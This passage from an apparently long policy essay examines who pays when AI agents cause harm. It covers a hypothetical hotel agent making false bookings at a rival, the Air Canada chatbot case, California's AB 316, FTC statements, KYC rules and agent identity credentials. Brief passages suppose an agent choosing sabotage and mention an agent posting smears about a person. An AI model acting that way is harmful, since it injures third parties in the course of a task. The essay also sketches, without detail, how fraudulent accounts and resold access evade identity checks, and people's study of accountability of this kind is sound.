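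The rival would face another obstacle in England, where negligence law seldom compensates a purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. The host had never dealt with the rival. In the Taskforce's view, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" when nobody was at fault, so here the rival would bear the loss.

Some stricter duties stay with whoever owes them, even if they give the job to somebody else. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce now thinks that anyone who owes such a duty would probably be liable for harm an AI caused, even if the decision to use AI was not negligent. A host owes a rival hotel no duty of this kind, but Parliament could create one. That would be a tidier way to make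 deployers pay than treating software as if it were an employee.

### Treating the agent's words as the company's own

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal did not need to rely on vicarious liability. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the airline's chatbot told him that he could pay the full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. In fact, he had to ask for it before flying. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

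The tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's own. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the decision's description of the chatbot as "still just a part of" the airline's website. According to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024), the tribunal found that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including tribunal fees.

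The Air Canada case was a small claim, and other courts don't have to follow it. It also helps the rival less than it might seem to. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline, on the airline's website, to one of its customers. The same reasoning would attribute the bookings to the hotel, because the agent was acting for the hotel when it made them, but the rival doesn't have the hotel's name.

If the customer ordered the false bookings, the rival could probably sue for deceit, but it would have to prove what somebody intended. Freshfields reports the Taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement amounts to deceit only if the developer or user meant it to be false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant someone to believe it. A Singapore court had to look for a state of mind behind software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a system failure led automated trades to go through at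 about 250 times the market rate. Solicitors Journal explains that the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program. That program always did the same thing with the same input, and an AI agent doesn't, so the nearest equivalent to the programmer may be whoever wrote the agent's instructions, and the rival would then need to find that person.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

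The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops defendants from arguing as Air Canada did. If a victim sues anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The law probably changes few results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this argument, citing Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final text addresses most of this objection by letting a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

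A victim in California still has to prove every part of the claim. A host could no longer say "the agent did it", but it could argue that the customer misused the agent in a way nobody could have foreseen. It would need evidence of what the customer did to make that argument convincingly, so the law may give some hosts a reason to identify their customers without requiring them to.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

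The FTC took a similar line in autumn 2026. In August, Holland & Knight (2026) still described the agency's approach as restrained, saying it pursued companies that lied about their AI products but had cut back on cases about what the products could do. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was much blunter at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson criticised companies for trying to escape liability by talking about agents as if they were people. Ferguson said that nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

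Ferguson thinks existing law is enough for now. He also said in a speech that "audit trails tell the real story", from which the columnist Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs of who authorised each task and what permissions the agent had. The speech is not a rule, but the FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models for safety. International Business Times' *The FTC Is Reportedly Opening a Major Probe* (2026) says the agency planned to demand information and testimony from top executives.

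Ferguson's record could reassure a host somewhat. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, arguing that a developer shouldn't answer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership, the agency cancelled the order in 2025. The FTC's position is therefore much clearer when a company's own agents do the damage, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, than when a host's customer misuses an agent. An FTC case also wouldn't necessarily get the rival its £20,000.

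### Why economists often favour making the employer pay

None of this law guarantees that the host will compensate the rival. The best arguments for a rule that would guarantee this come from economics.

One argument is that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, an idea that Gabison and Xian trace to a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. They point out that users often can't tell whether an agent is defective, and couldn't alter it if they could. AI companies answer that they can't anticipate what every user will do. Who should pay for the false bookings depends on whether the customer ordered them. A customer who did could have avoided the harm at no cost by not ordering them. If the customer only asked for more guests, the host was better placed to prevent the harm, because it could stop any agent from making hundreds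 of bookings at a single hotel.

Steven Shavell, a legal economist, made a second argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with £4,000 can't lose more than that in court, so the threat of a £20,000 judgment affects them no more than the threat of a £4,000 one. Such people take too little care and also do risky things that wouldn't be worthwhile if they had to pay for all the damage.

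Lewis Kornhauser in 1982 and Alan Sykes in 1984 applied this to employers. If the employer and employee can both pay and can bargain easily, it makes little difference which of them the law holds liable, because they can shift the cost between them through wages and contracts. The choice matters when the employee is too poor to pay. An employer that isn't liable then benefits from risky work without bearing its full cost, whereas one that is liable has a reason to hire carefully and supervise. Sykes thought the case for employer liability was stronger where the employer could observe how careful the employee was. A host that can see every request its agents send fits this description rather well, unlike a company that only rents out computers and can't see what its customers run on them.

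Jennifer Arlen showed in a 1994 article, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, that making a company pay for every detected crime can backfire. Monitoring staff discourages some crimes, but it also uncovers others that the company must then pay for. If the extra liability outweighs the benefit of the crimes prevented, the company does better by not monitoring, and higher penalties can make this worse.

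In May 2026, a Singapore government body published a discussion paper that considered strict liability, which makes someone pay whether or not they were careless. Solicitors Journal reports the worry that this would discourage companies from using agents and would treat careful and careless firms alike. The fairness objection is only partly right, because a careful firm has fewer accidents to pay for.

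### The false bookings in numbers

Suppose the rival can trace its £20,000 loss to the host 60% of the time, and the host can name the customer in 80% of those cases. The rival then has a 48% chance of identifying the customer. The table shows what each party would expect to pay if it alone were liable.

| Who is liable | Chance of paying | Amount | Expected payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
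| Host | 60% | £20,000 | £12,000 | Buys a £5,000 safeguard |
| Customer who can pay in full | 48% | £20,000 | £9,600 | Gives up a £3,000 gain |
| Customer with £4,000 | 48% | £4,000 | £1,920 | Attacks for the £3,000 gain |
| Host with better logs | 80% | £20,000 | £16,000 | Would rather not have the logs |

These figures assume that everyone compares average costs with average gains, that the rival always wins once it has a defendant, and that nobody pays legal fees. They also assume that the attack is certain without the safeguard and impossible with it. The £4,000 is everything a court could take from the poorer customer, including the £3,000 gain.

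Naming works well against a customer with money. Even if the host could name this customer in only 30% of the traced cases, the expected payment would be £3,600, which is more than the gain. But at this rate of tracing, naming would not deter the customer with £4,000 even if the host gave the name every time, because the expected payment would be 60% of £4,000, or £2,400, which is less than the gain. Of the measures in the table, only the host's safeguard would stop that customer's attack.

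The host's incentives aren't perfect either. It would refuse a £15,000 safeguard that prevented a £20,000 loss, because it expects to escape liability 40% of the time. Shavell's problem also applies to small hosts as much as to small hotels. A host with only £8,000 would expect to pay £4,800, slightly less than the safeguard costs, so it wouldn't buy it. A law that made hosts pay would probably have to make them carry insurance too.

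The last row is a small example of Arlen's problem. Better logs raise the chance of tracing the loss from 60% to 80%, which adds £4,000 to the host's expected bill. Any reduction for naming the customer must be at least 25% to offset that increase, since 75% of £16,000 is £12,000, the expected bill without better logs.

That 25% is a minimum, because it assumes that the logs are free, that they always identify the customer, and that the host would have no name to give without them. If the logs cost £1,000, the reduction has to exceed 31%. If the host could already name the customer in 80% of traced cases, it would get most of the benefit without better logs, and the reduction would have to reach 62.5%. But logs that helped the host prevent a quarter of the attacks would cover their cost even without a reduction.

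### Paying first and recovering from the customer

A legislature could make the host pay the rival and then let the host recover the money from the customer. The rival would get its £20,000 without needing the customer's name, and the host, which has a contract with the customer and probably their card details, would pursue the customer for the money.

English law already gives a host that pays the victim two ways to recover some or all of the money. The host's contract can require the customer to reimburse it. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, someone who has paid for damage can also claim a share from anyone else who was liable for it, and the court decides what share is fair. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the same route for a deployer that compensates a victim and then claims against the AI's developer.

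Employers have a similar right against their staff, though they seldom use it. In 1957 the House of Lords let an employer recover from a lorry driver who had carelessly reversed into his own father, a colleague. The employer's insurers were behind the claim, and it caused such resentment that the industry later agreed not to bring others like it unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. A customer who ordered false bookings would attract less sympathy than the driver if the host pursued them.

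Recovery improves the host's incentives because it leads the host to take the most care over the customers whom the threat of a lawsuit deters least. Against a customer who can pay in full, the host expects to recover £9,600 of its £12,000. It would then lose only £2,400 and wouldn't buy the safeguard, but that customer already has a good reason not to attack. Against the customer with £4,000, the host expects to recover only £1,920, so it still buys the safeguard.

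If Parliament wanted the host to take care in both cases, it could let the host recover only half. The host's expected loss with the richer customer would be £7,200, more than the safeguard costs. The customer would still expect to pay £4,800 for a £3,000 gain.

The right to recover also makes logs more valuable. If the logs always identify a customer who can pay, the host gets all its money back. If customers have only £4,000, the host would expect to pay £16,000 and recover £3,200, for a net cost of £12,800. Without the logs, its cost would be £10,080, so poor customers are also the ones a host has least reason to keep records on.

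Hosts would respond partly by charging more. One £20,000 payment a year, spread over 10,000 customers, comes to £2 each, which is unlikely to threaten the business. A host might also ask new customers for a deposit or refuse those with no assets. Either measure would be sensible in the false bookings case but hard on a small charity with no money and a harmless agent.

There are good reasons to make the host pay first for losses like the rival's, but this is less suitable when the victim wants more than money. A rich customer could reimburse the host and stay anonymous, much as companies in Victoria paid traffic fines to protect their drivers. Making the host pay also wouldn't help someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, because MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have had no separate deployer who could pay.

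### A smaller penalty for naming the person responsible

American prosecutors already reduce companies' penalties in return for the names of the people involved. The current terms date from 10 March 2026, when the US Justice Department adopted a single policy for nearly all corporate crime, but not antitrust. The department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* sets out three outcomes.

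1. If a company reports its own crime, cooperates fully and puts things right, and nothing makes the case especially serious, the department won't prosecute. The company must still give up its profits and compensate the victims.
2. If the company cooperates fully and puts things right but doesn't qualify for that, it normally gets an agreement not to prosecute, with 50% to 75% off the bottom of the range for its fine.
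3. In other cases, prosecutors decide what is appropriate.

Full cooperation includes disclosing the facts about everyone involved in the crime or responsible for it, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). It also requires the company to preserve documents and make employees available for interviews. The May 2025 version of the policy specified people "inside and outside" the company, wording that is more relevant to a host because its customers are outsiders.

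The department has changed how complete the list must be. Until 2015, naming individuals was one of several things a prosecutor might consider. That year, a memo by Sally Yates, then the deputy attorney general, made naming everyone involved a condition of any credit, so a company that left out a minor participant could lose all of it. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises Yates Memo* reports that a later deputy, Rod Rosenstein, found this impractical and limited the requirement to people "substantially involved in or responsible". In 2021, the department again required companies to name everyone involved.

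A reduction of 50% to 75% is well above the 25% that the host needs in the simplest version of the calculation. But companies earn it for everything they do under the policy, which doesn't specify how much of the reduction is for providing names. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the range replaced a fixed 75%, so the reduction is now harder to predict. Prosecutors must explain in each agreement why the company got the credit it did, which should eventually show other companies how much credit they can get for providing names.

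The best feature to copy is that victims get their compensation either way. If a host could cut the £20,000 it owed the rival by a quarter by naming the customer, the rival would have to recover the other £5,000 from a customer who might not have it. The reduction should come off a separate penalty instead. Suppose the host owed the rival £20,000 in every traced case, plus a £10,000 penalty to the state unless it named the customer. Without the logs, the host would expect to pay £18,000. With them, it would name the customer and expect to pay £16,000, so it would keep the logs, and the rival would still be owed the full £20,000. On the same assumptions as before, any penalty above about £6,700 would give the host enough reason to keep them.

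Rewarding a company for naming the person responsible also gives it a reason to name the wrong person. A company might blame a junior employee to protect an executive, and a host might name whichever customer was least likely to argue. The host should therefore have to produce logs that connect the customer to the bookings, and lose the reduction if the logs don't support the accusation. The customer also needs a chance to respond before the host receives the reduction, because the logs may show only whose agent made the false bookings, and not whether the customer asked for them.

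## Should companies have to verify who their customers are before an agent can act?

Even perfect logs wouldn't help the rival if the hotel had opened its account under a made-up name. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the host to verify the hotel's identity before running an agent for it.

### What banks have to check

Banks have worked under customer verification rules for decades, mainly because governments want to keep criminals and terrorists from moving money. An American bank has five main duties.

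1. It collects a new customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is a person.
2. It verifies these details, either from documents such as a passport or by comparing them with a credit agency's records or a public database. It also checks government lists of suspected terrorists.
3. If the customer is a company, the bank usually has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who runs it. Otherwise a criminal could hide behind a company with a respectable name.
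4. It keeps the identity information for five years after the account closes.
5. It watches for suspicious transactions and reports them to the US Treasury, normally within 30 days. It may not tell the customer.

Banks can finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, according to the *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), in which the FCC proposes similar rules for US phone companies. That would be too late to prevent false bookings by an AI agent, which could make hundreds on its first afternoon.

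Bank reports don't help victims directly either. They are confidential, and a private litigant generally can't obtain one.

Verification costs small firms more relative to their size. The US Government Accountability Office examined eleven banks and found that complying with all the anti-money-laundering rules took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. Checking customers' identities was one of the most expensive parts.

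People who want to hide their identity can often do so. For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to stay anonymous and emailed about 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. These firms weren't banks, but a shell company they created could then open an account with a bank or a host.

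Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that the whole anti-money-laundering system recovers less than 0.1% of criminal money. That figure is a poor measure of know-your-customer checks because it leaves out the crimes they discouraged. A host would also want the customer's name for a different reason, and a real hotel with a bank account and a registered office is much easier to identify than a professional money launderer.

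### The American plan for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US government proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The proposal stemmed from a 2021 executive order that told the Department of Commerce to propose rules for verifying foreign customers (Department of Commerce, 2024). Cloud companies can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would have faced questions too. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the companies' foreign resellers would also have had to run the checks.

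Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the plan was broad enough to cover proxy services, which pass on internet traffic and can hide where it came from. The plan would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers whose transactions could help train large AI models for use in cyberattacks.

The department seems never to have finished the rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a second executive order, which was the basis for the AI-training reports, but the 2021 order from the end of his first term still supported the identity checks. The March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

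Other proposals were narrower. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested in 2023 that cloud companies and other compute providers should check only customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required similar checks and made providers log the network addresses those customers used. Neither would have covered the hotel, because running an agent takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a model.

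More recent American bills also wouldn't require a general identity check. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages, which doesn't require keeping their names. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would register the companies that provide agents but doesn't clearly require them to verify their users.

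### Which AI companies check identity now

AI companies have begun checking some customers without being legally required to. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI planned to ask organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use certain models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now ask for proof of a person's identity, proof that a business exists, or both, depending on the product. A person needs an original physical ID and perhaps a selfie. A business may have to supply its registration number, and OpenAI may compare its details with official records.

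Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This rule is useful because someone who wants twenty verified accounts has to find twenty people.

OpenAI's strictest checks are for Daybreak, a programme that gives security researchers models that refuse fewer hacking requests. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the higher tier, Daybreak Red, also relaxes them on Astra. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through government ID and other identity checks and must sign in with a physical security key. The key makes it harder to rent out a verified account, since the owner would have to hand over the device or sign in for each renter. OpenAI has apologised for a technical problem in its verification process that led it to remove some researchers'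 access and ask them to reapply.

Anthropic followed in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases" but does not list them. Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also give a registration number. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic will disclose identity data if a valid legal process requires it.

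A hotel-booking agent probably wouldn't trigger any of these checks. Even if it did, the model provider would verify the host, not the hotel.

### Fake accounts and borrowed identities

A determined customer can obtain thousands of false accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. They bought access through services that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

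Anthropic nevertheless worked out who was responsible. It compared network addresses, payment methods and the data attached to requests, and traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It had not verified the account holders, so good records can sometimes make up for a missing identity check. But the three campaigns involved 16 million exchanges, and a customer who used one false account for one afternoon would leave far less to analyse.

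*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, in The Information, quotes someone in a run-down Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to American AI models. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the resellers advertise openly and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, describes the thousands of servers that hide where these users are. If a user's agent harmed someone, the model provider's records would lead to whoever had lent their name to the account.

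Identity checks have changed this trade without ending it. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reported in November that sellers now offer forged documents and real people who will hold a Claude account for somebody else. Having to buy these services makes hiding more expensive, which should put off some casual wrongdoers. But a victim could end up suing a poor student who rented out their passport for a small fee.

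### How American phone companies trace a robocall

Telephone companies face a problem similar to the one that arises when agents pass tasks to one another. An illegal robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded message, may pass through half a dozen companies before it reaches the recipient. The last company knows only which company handed it the call. American investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company along the route.

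An industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, now runs the search. The FCC describes the procedure in its 2024 report to Congress on robocalls.

1. A phone company, a call-screening service, an authority or a business that scammers are impersonating reports a suspicious call. The group's staff decide whether it looks unlawful and is worth tracing.
2. The group asks the company that delivered the call where it came from. That company enters the answer in a shared online system.
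3. The next company back does the same, and so on until the group reaches the company where the call started or hits a dead end. Since January 2024, each company has had 24 hours to reply.
4. The group can then give the authorities details of the caller and of any companies that actively helped.

A phone company that lets illegal calls through can lose its connection to the network. The FCC first tells the company to investigate the calls and stop them. Somos' *FCC's Latest Robocall Crackdown* describes a September 2025 case in which the company had 48 hours to explain what it was doing and 14 days to investigate and block the calls. If a company still doesn't comply after a last chance, the FCC orders the companies that receive calls directly from it to refuse them all. The FCC can also cut a company off more quickly by removing it from a database where every phone company must file an anti-robocall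 plan. Other phone companies may not accept calls directly from a company that has been removed.

The threat of disconnection matters because fines have worked badly. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the US government collected none of the robocall penalties it imposed in 2023. Between 2018 and late 2023, the FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two. In another case, a company agreed to a $10 million penalty but didn't have to pay because it had no money.

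The group started 3,606 traces of suspected robocalls in 2024, and another 1,408 of live calls. In 69% of completed traces, the company where the call started warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% the year before. These are decent results for a system that traces calls in days. But a warning is a mild penalty, and Americans get billions of automated calls a month, many of them legal. The traces also led to 714 phone companies, 275 of them for the first time. Starting an internet phone company with a rented server and a virtual office is cheap, so a dishonest one can presumably close and reopen under another name. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that in November 2026 the FCC tightened the conditions for getting phone numbers directly.

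Tracing an agent's action to a person depends on the first company in the chain verifying its customer. In 2024, Lingo Telecom carried robocalls that imitated a voice to mislead voters before New Hampshire's primary. American phone companies attach a digital signature to many calls, and Lingo gave these calls the highest grade, certifying that it knew the customer and that the customer had a right to use the number. The number belonged to someone else. When Lingo settled with the FCC, it agreed to collect its customers' registration records, tax numbers and physical addresses.

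### Tracing a task from agent to agent

Suppose the hotel's agent asks a marketing agent at a second company to find guests, and the marketing agent hires a browsing agent at a third company to fill in the booking forms. The rival sees only the third company's network address. Under a traceback rule, the third company would have 24 hours to name the second, the second would have another 24 to name the host, and the host would have another 24 to identify the hotel. The search would take at most three days, whereas France's rule for rented vehicles allows 45 days for each step.

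The rule would have to require each company to record who gave its agents each task. It might also have to require each company to know the company that sends it tasks. Mondaq's *FCC Targets Robocall Bad Actor Providers* explains that phone companies already have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies sending them calls aren't using them to pass on large amounts of illegal traffic. Under a similar duty, the browsing company would have to stop taking tasks from a marketing company that kept sending it false bookings.

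Unlike a phone call, a task can change as it passes from one agent to the next. The hotel may have asked for more guests, and the marketing agent may have decided to get them by sabotaging a competitor. A trace that collected only names would end at the hotel and miss the company whose agent chose sabotage. Each company should therefore have to keep the instructions its agent received and the ones it passed on.

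Cutting off a bad company would also be harder than it is among phone companies, which connect under licence and contract, because almost anyone can send a request to a booking page. The rival could block the third company's addresses, but the hotel could soon use another company. A register of approved hosts would help only if large sites refused agents from unregistered hosts.

### Codes on automated trades

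Financial markets identify the person or program behind each order in advance. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, requires every order to carry an operator ID that identifies the individual trader or, for an automated system, the person or team who runs it. Orders also show whether a human or a machine placed them. If an order looks manipulative, the exchange can contact the people responsible directly.

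The European Union's more detailed rules require exchanges to have their members mark automated orders and identify the algorithm that created each order and the person who initiated it. The records have separate fields for the client, the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell, and the person or algorithm that carried out the order. If several people or algorithms helped carry out an order, the firm decides which was mainly responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. This would be a good model for agents because it makes the company settle who was responsible before anything goes wrong.

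The name needn't be visible to other traders. Many European exchanges have members put short codes on their orders and supply the key separately. For the false bookings, the travel site would see a code for the host, one for the agent and one for the customer, and only the host would hold the key to the customer's. (The next section covers credentials that hide a name in this way.)

European rules also cover orders that pass through several firms. A firm that forwards a client's order can send the client's details with it, by agreement with the next firm. If it doesn't, it generally has to report the trade to the regulator as if it had executed the order itself. Under an equivalent rule for agents, the marketing company could attach the hotel's code to the task or else be treated as the customer. The browsing company wouldn't have to know the hotel, but the rival would have a code to trace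 even if the marketing company had since closed.

Codes add work to every request, while traceback adds work only after harm. Codes suit exchanges because the members are few, sign contracts and can lose their membership. A small hotel's booking page has no members, and the hotel would lose real guests if it turned away every request without a code. Large travel sites and payment networks could be the first to use codes, with traceback for everything else.

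### Who should have to prove their identity?

Checking every user is the broadest option, and the only one that would reliably have covered MJ Rathbun's operator, who was running an ordinary agent on ordinary models. It would also be expensive for the harm it prevented. If a check costs £2, verifying all 10,000 of the host's customers costs £20,000, as much as the rival lost in the attack. The checks would be worth the money only if they prevented at least one such attack or made the customer pay for it in full.

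A similar proposal for phone companies shows the opposition such a rule could face. The FCC is seeking comments on whether phone companies should collect a name, an address, a government ID number and a second phone number from every new or renewing customer. It also proposed penalties for each illegal call. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) urged the FCC to reconsider. CDT and EPIC (2026) argued that the burden would fall mainly on people who have no such ID and depend on prepaid phones, and that phone companies have a poor record of protecting private data. The rule was still a proposal when BGR's *Burner Phones Are Legal In The US* described it.

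Verifying only customers who use powerful models or risky functions would spare most people the check. OpenAI does roughly this with Daybreak, and it makes sense for hacking, where the most capable models can do the most damage. But making false bookings takes no special ability, so for an agent like the hotel's, the check would have to depend on what the agent can do, such as spending money, contacting strangers or making more than fifty bookings a day. The FCC is considering a similar rule for customers who make large numbers of calls. A dishonest customer could stay under the limit by splitting the work among twenty accounts, so the host would also have to look for accounts that act together.

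A third option is to check only business customers, as the EU requires online marketplaces to do with traders. Businesses already have registration numbers, and they have less claim to privacy than someone using an agent to ask about an illness. This would cover the hotel if it signed up as a business. But if the night manager opened a £10-a-month personal account, the host would have no reason to ask for identification.

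The International Center for Law & Economics would rather judge phone companies by results than give them all the same checklist, because phone companies know their customers and traffic better than a regulator does. A name-or-pay rule is similar. A host would owe £20,000 whenever it couldn't identify a customer, but it would decide for itself whom to check. The argument is weaker for small hosts that couldn't pay and don't have insurance.

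A combination of these rules looks best. Hosts could verify businesses and any other customer whose agent can spend money or contact large numbers of strangers, but no one else. Such a rule probably wouldn't have covered MJ Rathbun's operator, since the agent wrote only a few posts.

Whatever the scope of the rule, each host in a chain would probably need to check its own customers. The FCC declined to let phone companies rely on another company's checks because it feared a loophole. If hosts could rely on each other's checks, a marketing company with lax checks could pass its customers on to every other host as already verified.

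### Would users switch to downloadable models?

An identity check at a model provider has no effect on someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. Critics of these checks add that they could make matters worse by pushing dishonest users towards downloaded models. OpenAI could identify the Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns because the people behind them used ChatGPT rather than a model they ran themselves.

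Supporters can reply that many of these users would still need to rent computing power or a server. The largest downloadable models need more computing power than most people own, and an agent that runs all day needs a server. A KYC rule for hosts would cover people who rent either one, whichever model they use. Downloadable models also tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, and many people will show a passport to avoid the trouble of running their own model.

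The resale trade supports this reply. Users in China can download good models for free, yet enough of them pay for resold access to Claude and ChatGPT to support several businesses in one office building. When Anthropic began asking for identity documents, some sellers looked for people to hold the accounts. They probably would not have done this if all their customers were willing to switch to the free models.

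However, those customers wanted the best models, and someone planning false bookings or a smear doesn't need one, since a small model on a home computer can write an insulting blog post. The critics are therefore mostly right about simple harms, though mostly wrong about advanced hacking. For simple harms, it makes more sense to have the host, the payment company or the platform do the check, since the agent may need one of them whichever model it runs on.

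## How can an agent's action be traced to a person, and who would see the name?

Checking the hotel's identity puts a name in the host's files, but connecting the false bookings to that name also requires a trail of records from the bookings back to those files. Engineers have proposed several ways to build this trail, which differ considerably in who can read the name.

### One booking, from sign-up to investigation

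Suppose the hotel's agent made its false bookings through a large travel site, and both the site and the host used the kind of system that engineers now propose. Tracing the bookings to a person would take five steps.

1. The hotel proves who it is. The host checks its registration number against the company register and confirms that the night manager may act for it.
2. The agent gets limited authority. The night manager approves a credential, a short digital file stating which customer the agent acts for, what it may do and when the permission ends. It might allow ten bookings a day until the end of March.
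3. The agent signs its request. Its software holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for each booking. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.
4. The travel site checks the signature and the credential, and stores both with the time of the booking.
5. An investigator works backwards. The site's record leads to the host and a customer number, and the host's files lead from that number to the hotel.

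The signature and the site's record link the bookings to the agent, and the identity check and the credential link the agent to the hotel. The site doesn't need the hotel's name because a customer number is enough.

The limit on bookings is useful evidence as well as a safeguard. If the night manager had approved 500 bookings a day for an agent meant to attract guests, the hotel would struggle to blame the software. But an agent's actions are easier to limit than its purpose, because ten false bookings look much like ten real ones.

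### Identity binding, agent IDs and delegation

Chan and colleagues point out that existing logins already provide some identity binding. A bank knows whose account an agent used because it had to verify the customer's identity. Many other services know only a pseudonymous account, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable login.

The identity also has to attach to the agent instance, which Chan and colleagues distinguish from the model. An instance is the model together with the tools, memory and history it uses for one particular user. The host's 10,000 customers may all run the same model and software, so the rival could not work out which customer was responsible by identifying the software.

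An agent ID identifies a single instance of an agent and includes information such as which tools it can use and who has certified it. It can point to the user or to someone else who has accepted responsibility, such as an insurer. Agent IDs are useful only if other companies' software recognises them, so the first sites to require one will turn away many harmless agents.

Tobin South and colleagues worked out the credential in more detail in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three signed files called tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and states what the user has allowed the agent to do.

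Many agents use their user's password or an open browser session, so a site's records look the same whether the user or the agent made a booking. A delegation token lets the site tell them apart and lets the user cancel the agent's authority without closing the account.

South and colleagues also want to translate plain-English permissions into rules that a computer can enforce. This is easy for a specific permission such as "Spend up to £500 on these three advertising sites", but harder for a vague one such as "bring in more guests".

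### What Binding Agent ID does and doesn't prove

A valid signature shows only that some software used the right key. It doesn't show who was operating the agent or whether someone had replaced its code, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID*. Their system, BAID, tries to prove who the operator is and that the code hasn't been replaced.

1. The user stores a biometric template in the agent's settings, and the agent works only for an operator who matches it.
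2. An approved institution verifies that the user is a real person. The user then registers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter, and registers each agent there too. Anyone can look up which agents belong to which entry, but the entry needn't reveal the user's name.
3. When the agent deals with someone else, it supplies a credential showing what the user has authorised and a zero-knowledge proof that it is running the registered program. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the person checking it that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

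The proof relies on a short fingerprint of the program, C, which serves as the agent's identifier. The agent runs the program on a public input x and a private input w, gets an output y, and computes a proof π. The travel site then computes Verify(C, x, y, π), which returns "accept" only if the registered program can produce y from x and some private input, apart from a negligible chance of error. The site never sees w. In Lin and colleagues' prototype, this check takes milliseconds.

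If the false bookings came with a valid proof, the travel site would know that the registered program had made them. It might also know that the operator had matched the stored template. This would be good evidence against a hotel's claim that somebody had tampered with its agent.

However, the proof wouldn't show the site's operator what the night manager had asked for. The instruction could well be part of the private input, and then the same kind of proof would accompany both "find us more guests" and "fill the rival's rooms with false bookings". The proof also covers only the program that ran. If that program relies on a model on another company's computers to make its decisions, the model's answers are just more inputs, and the registered program may act very differently depending on them.

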